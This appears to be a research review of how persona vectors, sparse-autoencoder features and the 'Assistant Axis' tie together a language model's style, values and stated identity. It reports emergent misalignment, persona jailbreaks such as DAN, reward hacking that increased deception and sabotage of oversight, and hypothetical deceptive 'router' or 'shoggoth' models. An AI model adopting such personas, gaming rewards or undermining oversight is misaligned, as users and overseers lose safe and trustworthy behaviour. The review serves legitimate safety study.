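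## What inside the model links or separates these traits?

Behavioural tests can show that two traits change together, but not whether the same part of the model controls both. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. If a name, a tone and a willingness to do harm all depend on one pattern in these numbers, changing that pattern should change all three.

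Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the activation pattern for a trait. Given a trait such as "evil" and a short description of it, the system writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. It averages the model's activations over the answers that show the trait, does the same for the answers that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method uses five pairs of opposed system prompts and 20 questions, which makes 200 answers.

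Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in frank ones. The difference, (2, 0), is the direction for flattery. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes. If the model starts to flatter the user, the direction helps cause flattery and doesn't merely accompany it.

Anthropic's researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with the "evil" vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and steering with the sycophancy and hallucination vectors produced those traits. Fine-tuning on wrong answers to maths questions had a broader effect, making a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. The vectors for the three traits may point partly in the same direction. But a confident wrong answer could come from a malicious assistant or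 from one that invents facts, so the data might encourage several traits even if nothing inside the model linked them.

Adding the direction for an unwanted trait during training made the model pick up less of that trait. Anthropic explains that training no longer had to change the model's weights to produce the same effect. Subtracting the direction after training also reduced the trait, but it lowered scores on a knowledge test, so steering strongly along the direction can impair unrelated abilities.

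### Measuring overlap

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here are two invented directions, each of length 1:

style = (1, 0)

identity = (0.5, 0.87)

Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the cosine: 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5. A push of size 1 along the style direction therefore also moves the model 0.5 along the identity direction.

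A researcher who wants to change only the style can subtract the part of the style direction that it shares with identity, but this weakens the steering. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, the corrected direction doesn't move the model along identity, but it moves it only 0.75 as far along style. At a cosine of 0.9, it would move the model only 0.19 as far. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found a similar loss. Making all its personality directions perpendicular made steering much weaker, so the study separated only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

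Two traits can overlap in a model's activations without being coupled in its behaviour. For example, a model might give a new name only after its activations move a full unit along the identity direction, so a change in another trait that moved them 0.5 units would not affect its answers. The way the directions are extracted can also create overlap. Villain and pirate prompts both ask for role-play, so the two directions may share a role-play component even if villainy and piracy have nothing else in common. Conversely, two directions at right angles can affect the same behaviour if later layers combine them.

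A direction can also track a trait without giving much control over it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly orthogonal directions for the Big Five traits. These directions were useful for detecting personality, but the effect of steering with them depended on the context, and an explicit personality instruction in the prompt consistently overrode them.

### The "toxic persona" feature

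Averaging works only for traits that a researcher thinks to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find directions without being given a trait. This second network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then compared feature activity in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that most often caused misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

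The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) that give the model a new character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and turning it down in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every well-behaved one.

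Wang and colleagues also examined why training would strengthen this feature. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made every set of bad advice easier for the model to predict, and nearly every set of good advice harder. Gradient descent can therefore fit bad advice partly by strengthening a persona the model learned in pretraining. Both the persona selection model and the "easier solution" explanation predict this.

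Tone and values overlap here, because several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. The features' directions are more similar to each other than those of random features, but they aren't identical. Several features seem to control emergent misalignment, and their effects differ. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without increasing its factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them.

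A feature's activity can also change without a visible change in behaviour. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature rose substantially while the misalignment score stayed at zero. When Wang and colleagues retrained an insecure-code model on good health advice, misalignment nearly vanished, but the feature stayed above its original level. The feature was also not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, so it may matter mainly for the model-written datasets that researchers usually use.

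In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) connected these findings with identity. They trained copies of four smaller open models on good or bad advice in medicine, law and security. Training on bad advice, compared with good advice, strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity. In the copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature labelled "Assistant role-claims" reduced misaligned answers from 55 to 4 out of 240.

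This result may not show that identity directly affects values, because turning up a feature labelled "Polite uncertainty markers", which describes a manner of speaking, had much the same effect in Gemma 2 9B, where the rate fell from 27.5% to 1.25%. Both features may belong to the Assistant's usual way of answering, so that strengthening either one brings back the rest. Both could also simply make a model more cautious. The test scored how harmful the answers were, not what the model called itself, and the labels are another model's summaries of the text that activates each feature.

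Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 randomly chosen features in each of three models. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, so random disturbance doesn't explain the harmful effects. They didn't test whether random features could cure misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the feature that caused the most misalignment didn't reliably cure it, which again suggests that more than one mechanism controls misalignment.

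Strengthening a harmful feature through training wasn't always enough to produce misalignment either. For each of 23 such features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents that activated it most. The feature became more active in 21 cases. In further tests with the documents for three of the features, the human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment, even after another model had cleaned it up. Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents did, at rates of up to 10.8%. The researchers suggest that training may have to attach an existing persona to the Assistant, and that villainous answers do this better than stories about villains.

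### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main differences between whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as an editor or a jester, with 1,200 answers for each role. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations for the rest. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's default answers minus the average across the roles.

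This axis is close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. The Assistant is at one end of that direction, near consultants and reviewers, and bards and ghosts are at the other.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by giving the models roles already close to the Assistant, then asking for their names and backgrounds while steering them away from the Assistant. Qwen, told to be a debugger, normally replied that its name was Qwen. With some steering, it answered as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and with more, as a coder called C-17 who prayed to "the god of the code". Llama gave human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma gave nonhuman ones more often. At the extreme, both shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

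Steering a model along the axis also affects how often it gives harmful answers. Jailbreaks that assign a persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, and steering towards the Assistant made them significantly less effective. A gentler method, activation capping, acts only when the model drifts too far from the Assistant. If the minimum is 5 and an activation falls to 3 along the axis, capping adds 2, but it leaves a value of 6 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

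One direction inside the model influences its name, style and values, though not equally. Lu and colleagues report that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many roles, a model's position along this direction after one exchange correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers in the next, accounting for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Moving away from the Assistant makes it possible for the model to adopt other values, but which ones it adopts depends largely on the character it moves towards.

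The axis averages everything that distinguishes the Assistant from hundreds of characters, so its effect on all three traits is also unsurprising. The judge put each answer in only one category: Assistant, human, nonhuman or mystical. The first three concern identity and the last concerns style, so these results can't show how often a model adopted a mystical style but kept its own name. A better test would use a direction extracted from answers that differ only in the name the model gives itself.

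Ordinary requests about style can also move a model along the axis. Conversations about writing mostly stayed close to the Assistant, but requests for a particular voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one, were among the messages that moved models away from it.

Part of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models, which then completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant on existing ideas of helpful people and add the claim of being an AI later. The main differences between roles were also nearly identical in Gemma's base and post-trained models. This is weaker evidence because the base model was reading answers that the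 post-trained model had written.

The three models in the main experiments are not frontier models and did not use written reasoning. The main directions that distinguish the roles also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

### Three attention heads and a feature for a name

The residual stream combines the outputs of many layers, so a direction found there doesn't show where in the model a trait comes from. Izawa and colleagues looked for the source of six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser") in the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three heads in layer 20 contributed most to all six personas. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in layer 14 contributed most.

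Steering any of these heads made the personas stronger. The researchers also switched off the main persona heads in Qwen, starting with those in layer 20, while prompting the model to adopt the persona. The persona weakened sharply, but the answers stayed coherent and scores on a knowledge test barely changed.

Izawa and colleagues call these "style modulation heads", but the name is too narrow because the same heads serve both humour and evil. The experiment separates persona from factual knowledge, but it does not separate style from values. A head's output is a list of numbers, so one head can carry different directions for different traits. None of the six personas included a change of name.

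Harmful traits seem to depend on other parts of the model as well. Steering only the three heads gave the best balance of persona and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons, and all four exceptions were attempts to increase evil, sycophancy or hallucination. In Qwen, for example, steering the three heads produced about twice as much humour as steering the best position in the residual stream (60.7 against 29.6), but less evil than steering the whole layer's attention output (18.2 against 25.8). Izawa and colleagues also conclude that harmful responses involve more than style.

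In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) report the clearest candidate for a separate identity control, a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that made the model identify itself as ChatGPT when they turned it up. They found it by comparing gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model using a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models. Their version reserves some features for each model alone. A different feature controlled gpt-oss-20b's refusals on copyright grounds, and turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

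The same model thus has different features for a name and for a kind of refusal. Their effects could still overlap, because the only reported effect of the ChatGPT feature is on claims to be ChatGPT. Scoring refusals and prose style at the same steering strengths would show whether the name can change without changing them. The feature's automatic label was just "OpenAI", so the feature may represent the company in general rather than the model's account of itself.

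Most features that the crosscoder search assigned to only one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some features appeared in only two of three training runs. A feature exclusive to gpt-oss-20b shows only that DeepSeek's activations have no matching direction, so DeepSeek may still encode information about ChatGPT.

In the same study, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a persona vector for "evil" in Llama with all 131,072 features in another crosscoder. The best match had a cosine of only 0.35, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length (0.35²). The broad "evil" direction may therefore be a blend of many narrower features, although the crosscoder could also have missed a single feature for evil.

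### Shared and separate controls

Traits can be partly linked and partly separate within the same model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an agent with five vectors, each meant for a different trait, such as persistence or deference. All five mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. But the vectors' effects also differed. The autonomy vector raised code execution from 0% to 48% of the agent's tool calls, while the tool-use vector made the agent search the web almost constantly.

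Other traits separate much better. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be nervous changed its carelessness by only 18% as much as its nervousness. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that some methods combine trait directions as if they were independent, while Bhandari and colleagues found that the Big Five directions depend on each other. The choice of traits probably explains part of this disagreement. An agent that acts more on its own almost has to defer less, whereas a nervous person can be careful or careless.

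Style seems easier to steer than character. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), style and formatting traits reached some of the highest scores at moderate steering strengths, while scores for personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and fell sooner as the strength increased. An experimenter who stops as soon as the style changes could therefore conclude that style and character are independent when they only differ in how sensitive they are to steering.

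The internal evidence supports both a shared control and several narrower, overlapping ones. The shared control tracks how closely a model's behavior matches its default Assistant. It is better established, because steering it changed stated identity and harmfulness in three model families. The narrower controls can shift particular tones or kinds of harm, and the sarcasm features suggest that some of them combine tone with values. The evidence for a separate control over the name a model gives itself is much weaker, since it comes mainly from one feature in one small model. A stronger test would steer style, values and stated identity in turn in the same model, and score all three each time.

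## Does stronger reasoning let a model separate these traits?

Most models that researchers have steered along a persona direction answer immediately. A reasoning model writes out intermediate thinking first, so it could distinguish a text's style from its author's motives before answering. This might loosen the link between style, values and stated identity, but that is largely untested. No study found so far varies a model's reasoning and measures all three traits, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

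"Stronger reasoning" is also ambiguous. A developer can build a larger or better model, let the same model think longer before answering, or train it with more reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well (such as code that passes its tests) instead of giving the model answers to copy. New releases often change all three, so comparing an old assistant with a new reasoning model can't show which change mattered.

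### Three hypotheses

More capable models may separate traits more clearly. A weak model may treat rude and harmful answers as much the same thing, while a stronger one may represent manner and motive separately and change only the one the training data requires.

Stronger models might instead link traits more tightly, because they can learn more about an author from weaker clues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model estimates that Claude would be 1.05 times as likely as GPT to write each of 20 answers, while a stronger model picks up more clues and estimates 1.2 times. If both start with odds of 1 to 15 that the author is Claude, the weak model ends at a 15% probability of Claude and the strong one at 72%. The same skill could also loosen the link, because a model that can tell that GPT is imitating Claude has less reason to call itself Claude.

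Heavy reinforcement learning might also move a model's behaviour away from any character it learned in pretraining. If rewards favour whatever solves the task, the traits that change together may not be traits that usually occur together in people.

| Hypothesis | Larger or better model | More thinking | More reinforcement learning on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer separation | Side effects on other traits shrink | Side effects shrink | No clear prediction |
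| Finer reading of clues | Side effects grow | Side effects grow, mainly where clues are subtle | No clear prediction |
| Drift away from character | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Side effects follow what earned reward, not what fits a character |

### Larger models

Larger models tend to show more emergent misalignment, which favours the finer reading of clues. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment had a correlation with model size of 0.67 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on reckless medical advice. However, the medical result is a poor measure of coupling. Their misalignment test includes questions about human safety, so a model can fail it by doing what it was trained to do, and all 12 models trained on medical advice failed. The correlation with size was 0.72 on their test of false answers, which overlaps less with the medical training.

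The teacher experiment suggests the same, since larger models from two families took on a teacher's name more readily than smaller ones. But a larger model may learn the training task more thoroughly, and Schreiber and Goldstein correlated size with misalignment itself, without dividing by how much each model had learned. The trend also comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion parameters (weights). Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were less misaligned, though the result wasn't statistically significant.

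The better aligned a model was before training on insecure code, the more alignment it lost (r = −0.60), and controlling for model size hardly changed this. Some of the apparently tighter coupling in the best models may therefore be due to their having more alignment to lose.

*Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) studied emergent misalignment in reasoning models. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, its Qwen3-32B showed misalignment in about 42% of cases after medical training, compared with 0–9% for Qwen3-8B. The larger model showed none after training on insecure code. Being able to reason in writing evidently doesn't make a model immune to emergent misalignment, but we can't tell from comparing two model sizes what the reasoning itself contributed.

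Misalignment and an increase in false answers don't always occur together, even in affected models. Schreiber and Goldstein saw at least one of the two in 15 cases, but both in only five of them.

### Thinking before answering

The cleanest way to test the effect of thinking is to run the same weights with thinking on and off, because model families differ in how readily they take on a character. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which of 43 assigned personas had written a post. The classifiers were right 50.8% of the time for Gemma's posts and 42.7% for Magistral's, against about 2% for guessing, and Qwen's personas were the hardest to recognise. In a comparison between a reasoning model from one family and an ordinary model from another, the family difference could easily hide the effect of reasoning.

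Most studies that compare models with reasoning on and off test whether a model can separate these traits when asked, usually by having it play a role or write like a particular person. Reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) compared 17 models with and without written reasoning on six role-play benchmarks. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four of them and raise scores on the other two. A closer look at one small Qwen model suggested that reasoning hurt role-play because the model had to divide its attention between the problem and the role, and because the formal style of its reasoning carried over into speech that should have been vivid.

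That leak is a kind of coupling, because the way a model reasons changes the way it writes. *Thinking in Character* (2025) tried to prevent it by training models to reason in the character's voice and to switch between strict logic and vivid portrayal as the scene requires. The method improved role-play significantly, which suggests that the form of the reasoning matters more than whether the model reasons at all. More reasoning does not always help. *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2025) had a model question itself about its character before each reply, and performance rose up to a chain length of five and then fell.

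Imitating real people gives similarly mixed results:

| Study | Task | Effect of turning thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| *MIRROR* (2026) | Writing in a particular user's manner | Two of three scores rose in Qwen3-1.7B; all three fell in Qwen3-4B |
| *OmniSimulator* (2026) | Simulating users from their past behaviour | Little or no consistent gain across Qwen models |
| *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) | Predicting individual people's survey answers | Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points |

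In the survey study, thinking brought the spread of Gemma 4's answers closer to that of the real respondents, from 0.83 to 0.93 of the true variance. A model that thinks may therefore answer less often as one typical person would, even if it gets hardly any more individual answers right.

Some evidence suggests that thinking helps a model read weak clues. *PerSo* (2026) tested how well Qwen3.5 models understood people in persuasion scenarios. With thinking on, accuracy at identifying emotions, which people often only hint at, rose from 35.75% to 41.25% in the 35-billion-parameter model and from 41.0% to 48.75% in the 397-billion one. Thinking helped little where people stated things openly, and the 35-billion model's accuracy at identifying intentions fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. The models were interpreting characters rather than taking on their traits, so these results don't establish that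 they would also infer more about the Assistant from subtle training data.

Thinking seems less useful for telling a convincing manner from sound content. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B sources of varying quality, with thinking on and off. A specious description of the method made a source much less influential, but impossible statistics influenced the models almost exactly as much as valid ones. Thinking changed how strongly presentation affected the models, but it didn't make any of them better at spotting the impossible statistics. If a model can't tell a scientific manner from sound science even with thinking on, it may not separate manner from motive in its training data either.

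### What reasoning traces say about identity

Reasoning models seem to identify themselves more accurately than older assistants do. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on identity questions. These models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason in writing, were much easier to confuse, especially about whether they were Claude. But the reasoning models were also newer, and stronger identity training would produce the same result.

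A model that gives its name correctly may still not keep checking its role. *Echoing* (2025) studied agents that slipped out of assigned roles while talking to other agents. Their reasoning rarely included a check such as whether a customer's agent was starting to sound like the seller, and often seemed to justify decisions they had already made.

A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. They attribute this to a strong habit of answering "No" to such simple questions. A name learned in fine-tuning could be a habit too, so a model might reason correctly that it is Qwen and still introduce itself as Claude.

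In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal activations rather than its written reasoning. They used the method behind persona vectors to find directions for eight "personas", then measured how strongly the activations pointed along each direction at every token. "Polylogue" refers to the resulting eight curves and doesn't imply that the model contains eight voices.

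The eight personas are stages of problem-solving, such as planner, solver and verifier, so the study provides little evidence about names or values. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a response, and the direction for the arbiter, the persona that commits to an answer, was strongest at the end. In the DeepSeek model, strong activity along the monitor direction at the final step was the best sign of a wrong answer. But the eight directions did not clearly predict correctness better than random directions did. Their ranking at each paragraph matched the visible stage of the reasoning better than a simple guess based on frequency in only two of four models.

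Herrmann and colleagues then strengthened or weakened the most predictive directions at particular paragraphs. Accuracy rose in three models, by 0.8 to 4.4 points, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

By one measure, the eight personas spanned 3.74 independent directions in the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B assistant but only 1.85 to 2.83 in the three reasoning models, so the roles overlapped more in the reasoning models. This is at most weak evidence that reasoning models separate roles less clearly, because the comparison covers only four models, which differ in size and origin. It would be much more relevant to repeat the measurement with directions for honesty, tone and stated name, in one model before and after reasoning training.

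### Reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues, who found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, came closest to testing reasoning and persona together. They also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these cases. A version without safety training was affected more, perhaps because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour the model already sometimes produces.

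The reasoning also changed. Before this training, o3-mini's reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. In copies rewarded for wrong advice, it sometimes mentioned another character instead, such as a "bad boy", "AntiGPT" or DAN ("Do Anything Now", a persona from a well-known jailbreak). Copies rewarded for correct advice mentioned such characters on far fewer prompts.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour by moving it towards a character. Fine-tuning on a misaligned model's answers gives the student thousands of words to imitate, whereas the reward here was a single number for each response. So little information still produced broad misalignment, which suggests that the model already had a suitable character to move towards. However, the mentions of a "bad boy" in the model's reasoning may describe its behaviour rather than the cause. Wang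 and colleagues didn't measure writing style or ask the models their names outside the reasoning.

Helpful traits can also generalise. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour across different domains and under adversarial prompts.

Both experiments rewarded behavior that reveals something about character, such as giving bad advice. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards correct mathematics or working code, so it tests the idea of drift more directly. The closest evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) did find emergent misalignment after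 reward hacking, and an intervention similar to inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment. If the same hacks cause less misalignment when the prompt allows them, then what they imply about the Assistant probably still matters under reinforcement learning.

Hunter and colleagues found that training by reward and training on examples have different side effects, which fits the idea of drift better. All of these experiments used far less reinforcement learning than a leading reasoning model receives, so they can't rule out that the effect appears with more of it.

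### Is there anything besides the Assistant?

The idea that reinforcement learning could move a network away from playing a character is part of a wider debate about the persona selection model. Even if the persona selection model correctly describes the Assistant, the rest of the network might have its own aims. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and leave the question open.

In the "shoggoth" picture, named after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could drop the role in an unusual situation. In the "operating system" picture, the network is like janus's simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. The "router" picture falls between these, with a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever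 a user loses interest. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if no character cared about it.

A router could also make a system deceptive even if none of its characters is dishonest. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows what happened and lies, or to switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Bob would answer sincerely, so testing his values would reveal nothing wrong.

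Marks and colleagues point out that existing characters are easy to reuse, and that almost all post-training consists of conversations in which a helpful person could plausibly give the rewarded answer. Post-trained models also continue ordinary text much as base models do, with no sign of a hidden agent. In one exception, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Claude likes one of them, a dice problem, and dislikes the other, planning to poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. For the base model, both figures were usually near 50%.

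The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. This could mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences (the shoggoth view) or that the Assistant's traits have affected the simulation of other people (the operating-system view). The result is consistent with both, but it counts against the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text.

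Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also challenge the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six open models on harmful datasets and tested whether the base model's activations could predict which questions would later receive evil answers. The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half. They argue that if a model had simply become an evil person, how evil its answers are should not depend on how closely a question resembles the training data.

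To test this, they compared fine-tuned models with the same models under a system prompt telling them to be evil. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and only −0.08 under the prompt. But the second average includes values as different as −0.66 for Olmo, which is about the same as its correlation after fine-tuning (−0.65), and +0.69 for Gemma. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the persona account, because the prompt tells the model to be evil everywhere, while a model trained on examples has to infer when the new character applies. The results refute a wholesale switch to an evil character, but they are compatible with a change in character whose strength depends on the situation, which Marks and colleagues' account allows.

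*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may also make a model's characters less distinct from one another, as well as making the Assistant darker. An experimenter could then mistake a general loss of variety for a link between two traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that a model could in principle behave in consistent ways that no psychological description fits, and such a pattern wouldn't count as a persona.

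### Personas in much stronger systems

Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to give models more room to develop goals that don't belong to any character. Networks with random initial weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without any human character to copy. But in their experience, the persona account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. Newer models also train on text about earlier chatbots, which gives them a richer idea of an AI assistant to draw on.

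The blog post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes that the persona account is roughly right today but argues that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The pretraining text contains no examples of a kind superintelligence, so a model that reinforcement learning makes superintelligent must extrapolate what a superintelligent Claude would value in situations no human has had to think about. Human values change through experience and reflection, while the model's would change through training on huge numbers of maths and coding problems. The writer sees no reason to expect the two processes to produce the same values.

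The post also suggests that a character can influence which options the model thinks of and which one it chooses. If a baby is between a robot and the coffee machine, a friendly character won't think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea. As reinforcement learning makes the model's search through options more efficient, the character might have less influence on both steps.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Another expected motives from earlier training to persist, because a model wouldn't decide at some threshold that it had to predict what a superintelligence does. This reader saw the danger as a character that only pretended to be good and stops pretending once it has power. A third argued that reinforcement learning mostly reinforces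 lucky attempts that the existing character would have made anyway, which limits how far it can change the model. Others proposed using human-level AI researchers, whose characters are well represented in pretraining text, to solve the problem for stronger systems.

The argument from luck is the most useful for current models because researchers can test it. They can sample the original model thousands of times to see how often it produces a behaviour that appears after reinforcement learning. If it sometimes does, the training may only have selected that behaviour. If it almost never does, selection among existing characters is a less convincing explanation. Persistence is harder to test because nobody can yet observe a model crossing the relevant threshold.

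### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would use three sizes of a model from one family, each able to answer with or without thinking. At each size, the experimenter would fine-tune separate copies on another assistant's style with names removed, on a new name, and on harmful advice, each with a matched control. Five runs of each fine-tune and each control would make 90 fine-tunes (3 sizes × 3 traits × 2 for trained and control × 5 runs). The experimenter would then test every copy with thinking on and off, measure all three traits in the final answers, and calculate the coupling from the trained trait to each of the others.

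Using coupling instead of the raw side effects matters most when comparing model sizes. If a larger model learns twice as much of the style and claims the new name twice as often, its coupling hasn't changed. Before training, the experimenter should also measure how close the test questions are to the training data in each model's activations, since Li and colleagues' results suggest that this closeness affects how far a behaviour spreads.

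The experiment also needs controls for thinking. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that when users turn thinking off in hybrid models, the answers are still longer and contain more reflective phrases than an ordinary assistant's. Turning thinking off therefore only weakens it, so the experiment should include an ordinary version of the same model. A copy given irrelevant text as long as the reasoning before it answers would show whether any effect comes from reasoning or just from extra text.

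Suppose that a style-trained copy claims the new name 20 points more often than its control with thinking off, but only 5 points more often with thinking on. Reasoning may have separated style from identity, or the model may have remembered its name from post-training, written "I am Qwen" in its reasoning, and then repeated it in the answer. The experimenter could test this by removing every mention of a name from the reasoning before the model answers. If the model still went back to its old name, the reasoning would have an effect beyond restating that name. The values tests would be another check, because remembering a name shouldn't by itself undo a shift in opinions.

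To test for drift, the experimenter would repeat the experiment on checkpoints saved during one long run of reinforcement learning on maths and code. If the model's behaviour comes to depend less on a character, the side effects at later checkpoints should be harder to predict from the traits that go together in people and fictional characters. This is the most expensive part, and few groups outside the large developers could train a model for long enough to make a negative result convincing.

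## Can developers set style, values and identity independently?

Developers can do this to some extent. Fine-tuning an assistant on data aimed at its tone, conduct or name usually changes the targeted trait. It is less certain that the other traits stay the same, because studies of these methods mostly measure only the trait they target.

### Character training

Character training is post-training aimed at an assistant's manner and values instead of its skills. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3, as Lambert explains in the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*. Companies don't publish their full procedures, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version in *Open Character Training* (2025) and used it to give three small models 11 personas each. Some personas, such as the poetic one, mainly concern style, while others, such as the loving and misaligned ones, concern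 values.

The procedure begins with a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's list, for example, includes a statement that the model isn't afraid to tease people gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, while the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then makes the model in training more likely to produce the in-character answers relative to its own plain ones. In the last step, the partly trained model writes 10,000 pieces of self-reflection, such as a long biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on this text.

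The model's self-description changes before it writes the biographies. After being trained to be nonchalant, Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". It kept the same name and maker, but its explanation of the name matched its new manner.

A model can also change its manner without changing its decision. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one sentence. Sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions refused too, each in its own style. This is only one question, though, and the sarcastic version also pointed the user to legal supplements.

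A broader test found that traits change together. Maiya and colleagues gave each model pairs of traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one trait from each pair without saying which. GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait each of 25,000 answers showed, and the researchers used these judgments to rate the traits, much as chess players are rated from their games. The constitutions describe only desired traits, but training also made the models less likely to choose the opposite ones. The loving persona, for instance, became less arrogant. Training on the loving constitution also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge, so some of this agreement may reflect that model's version of a loving assistant.

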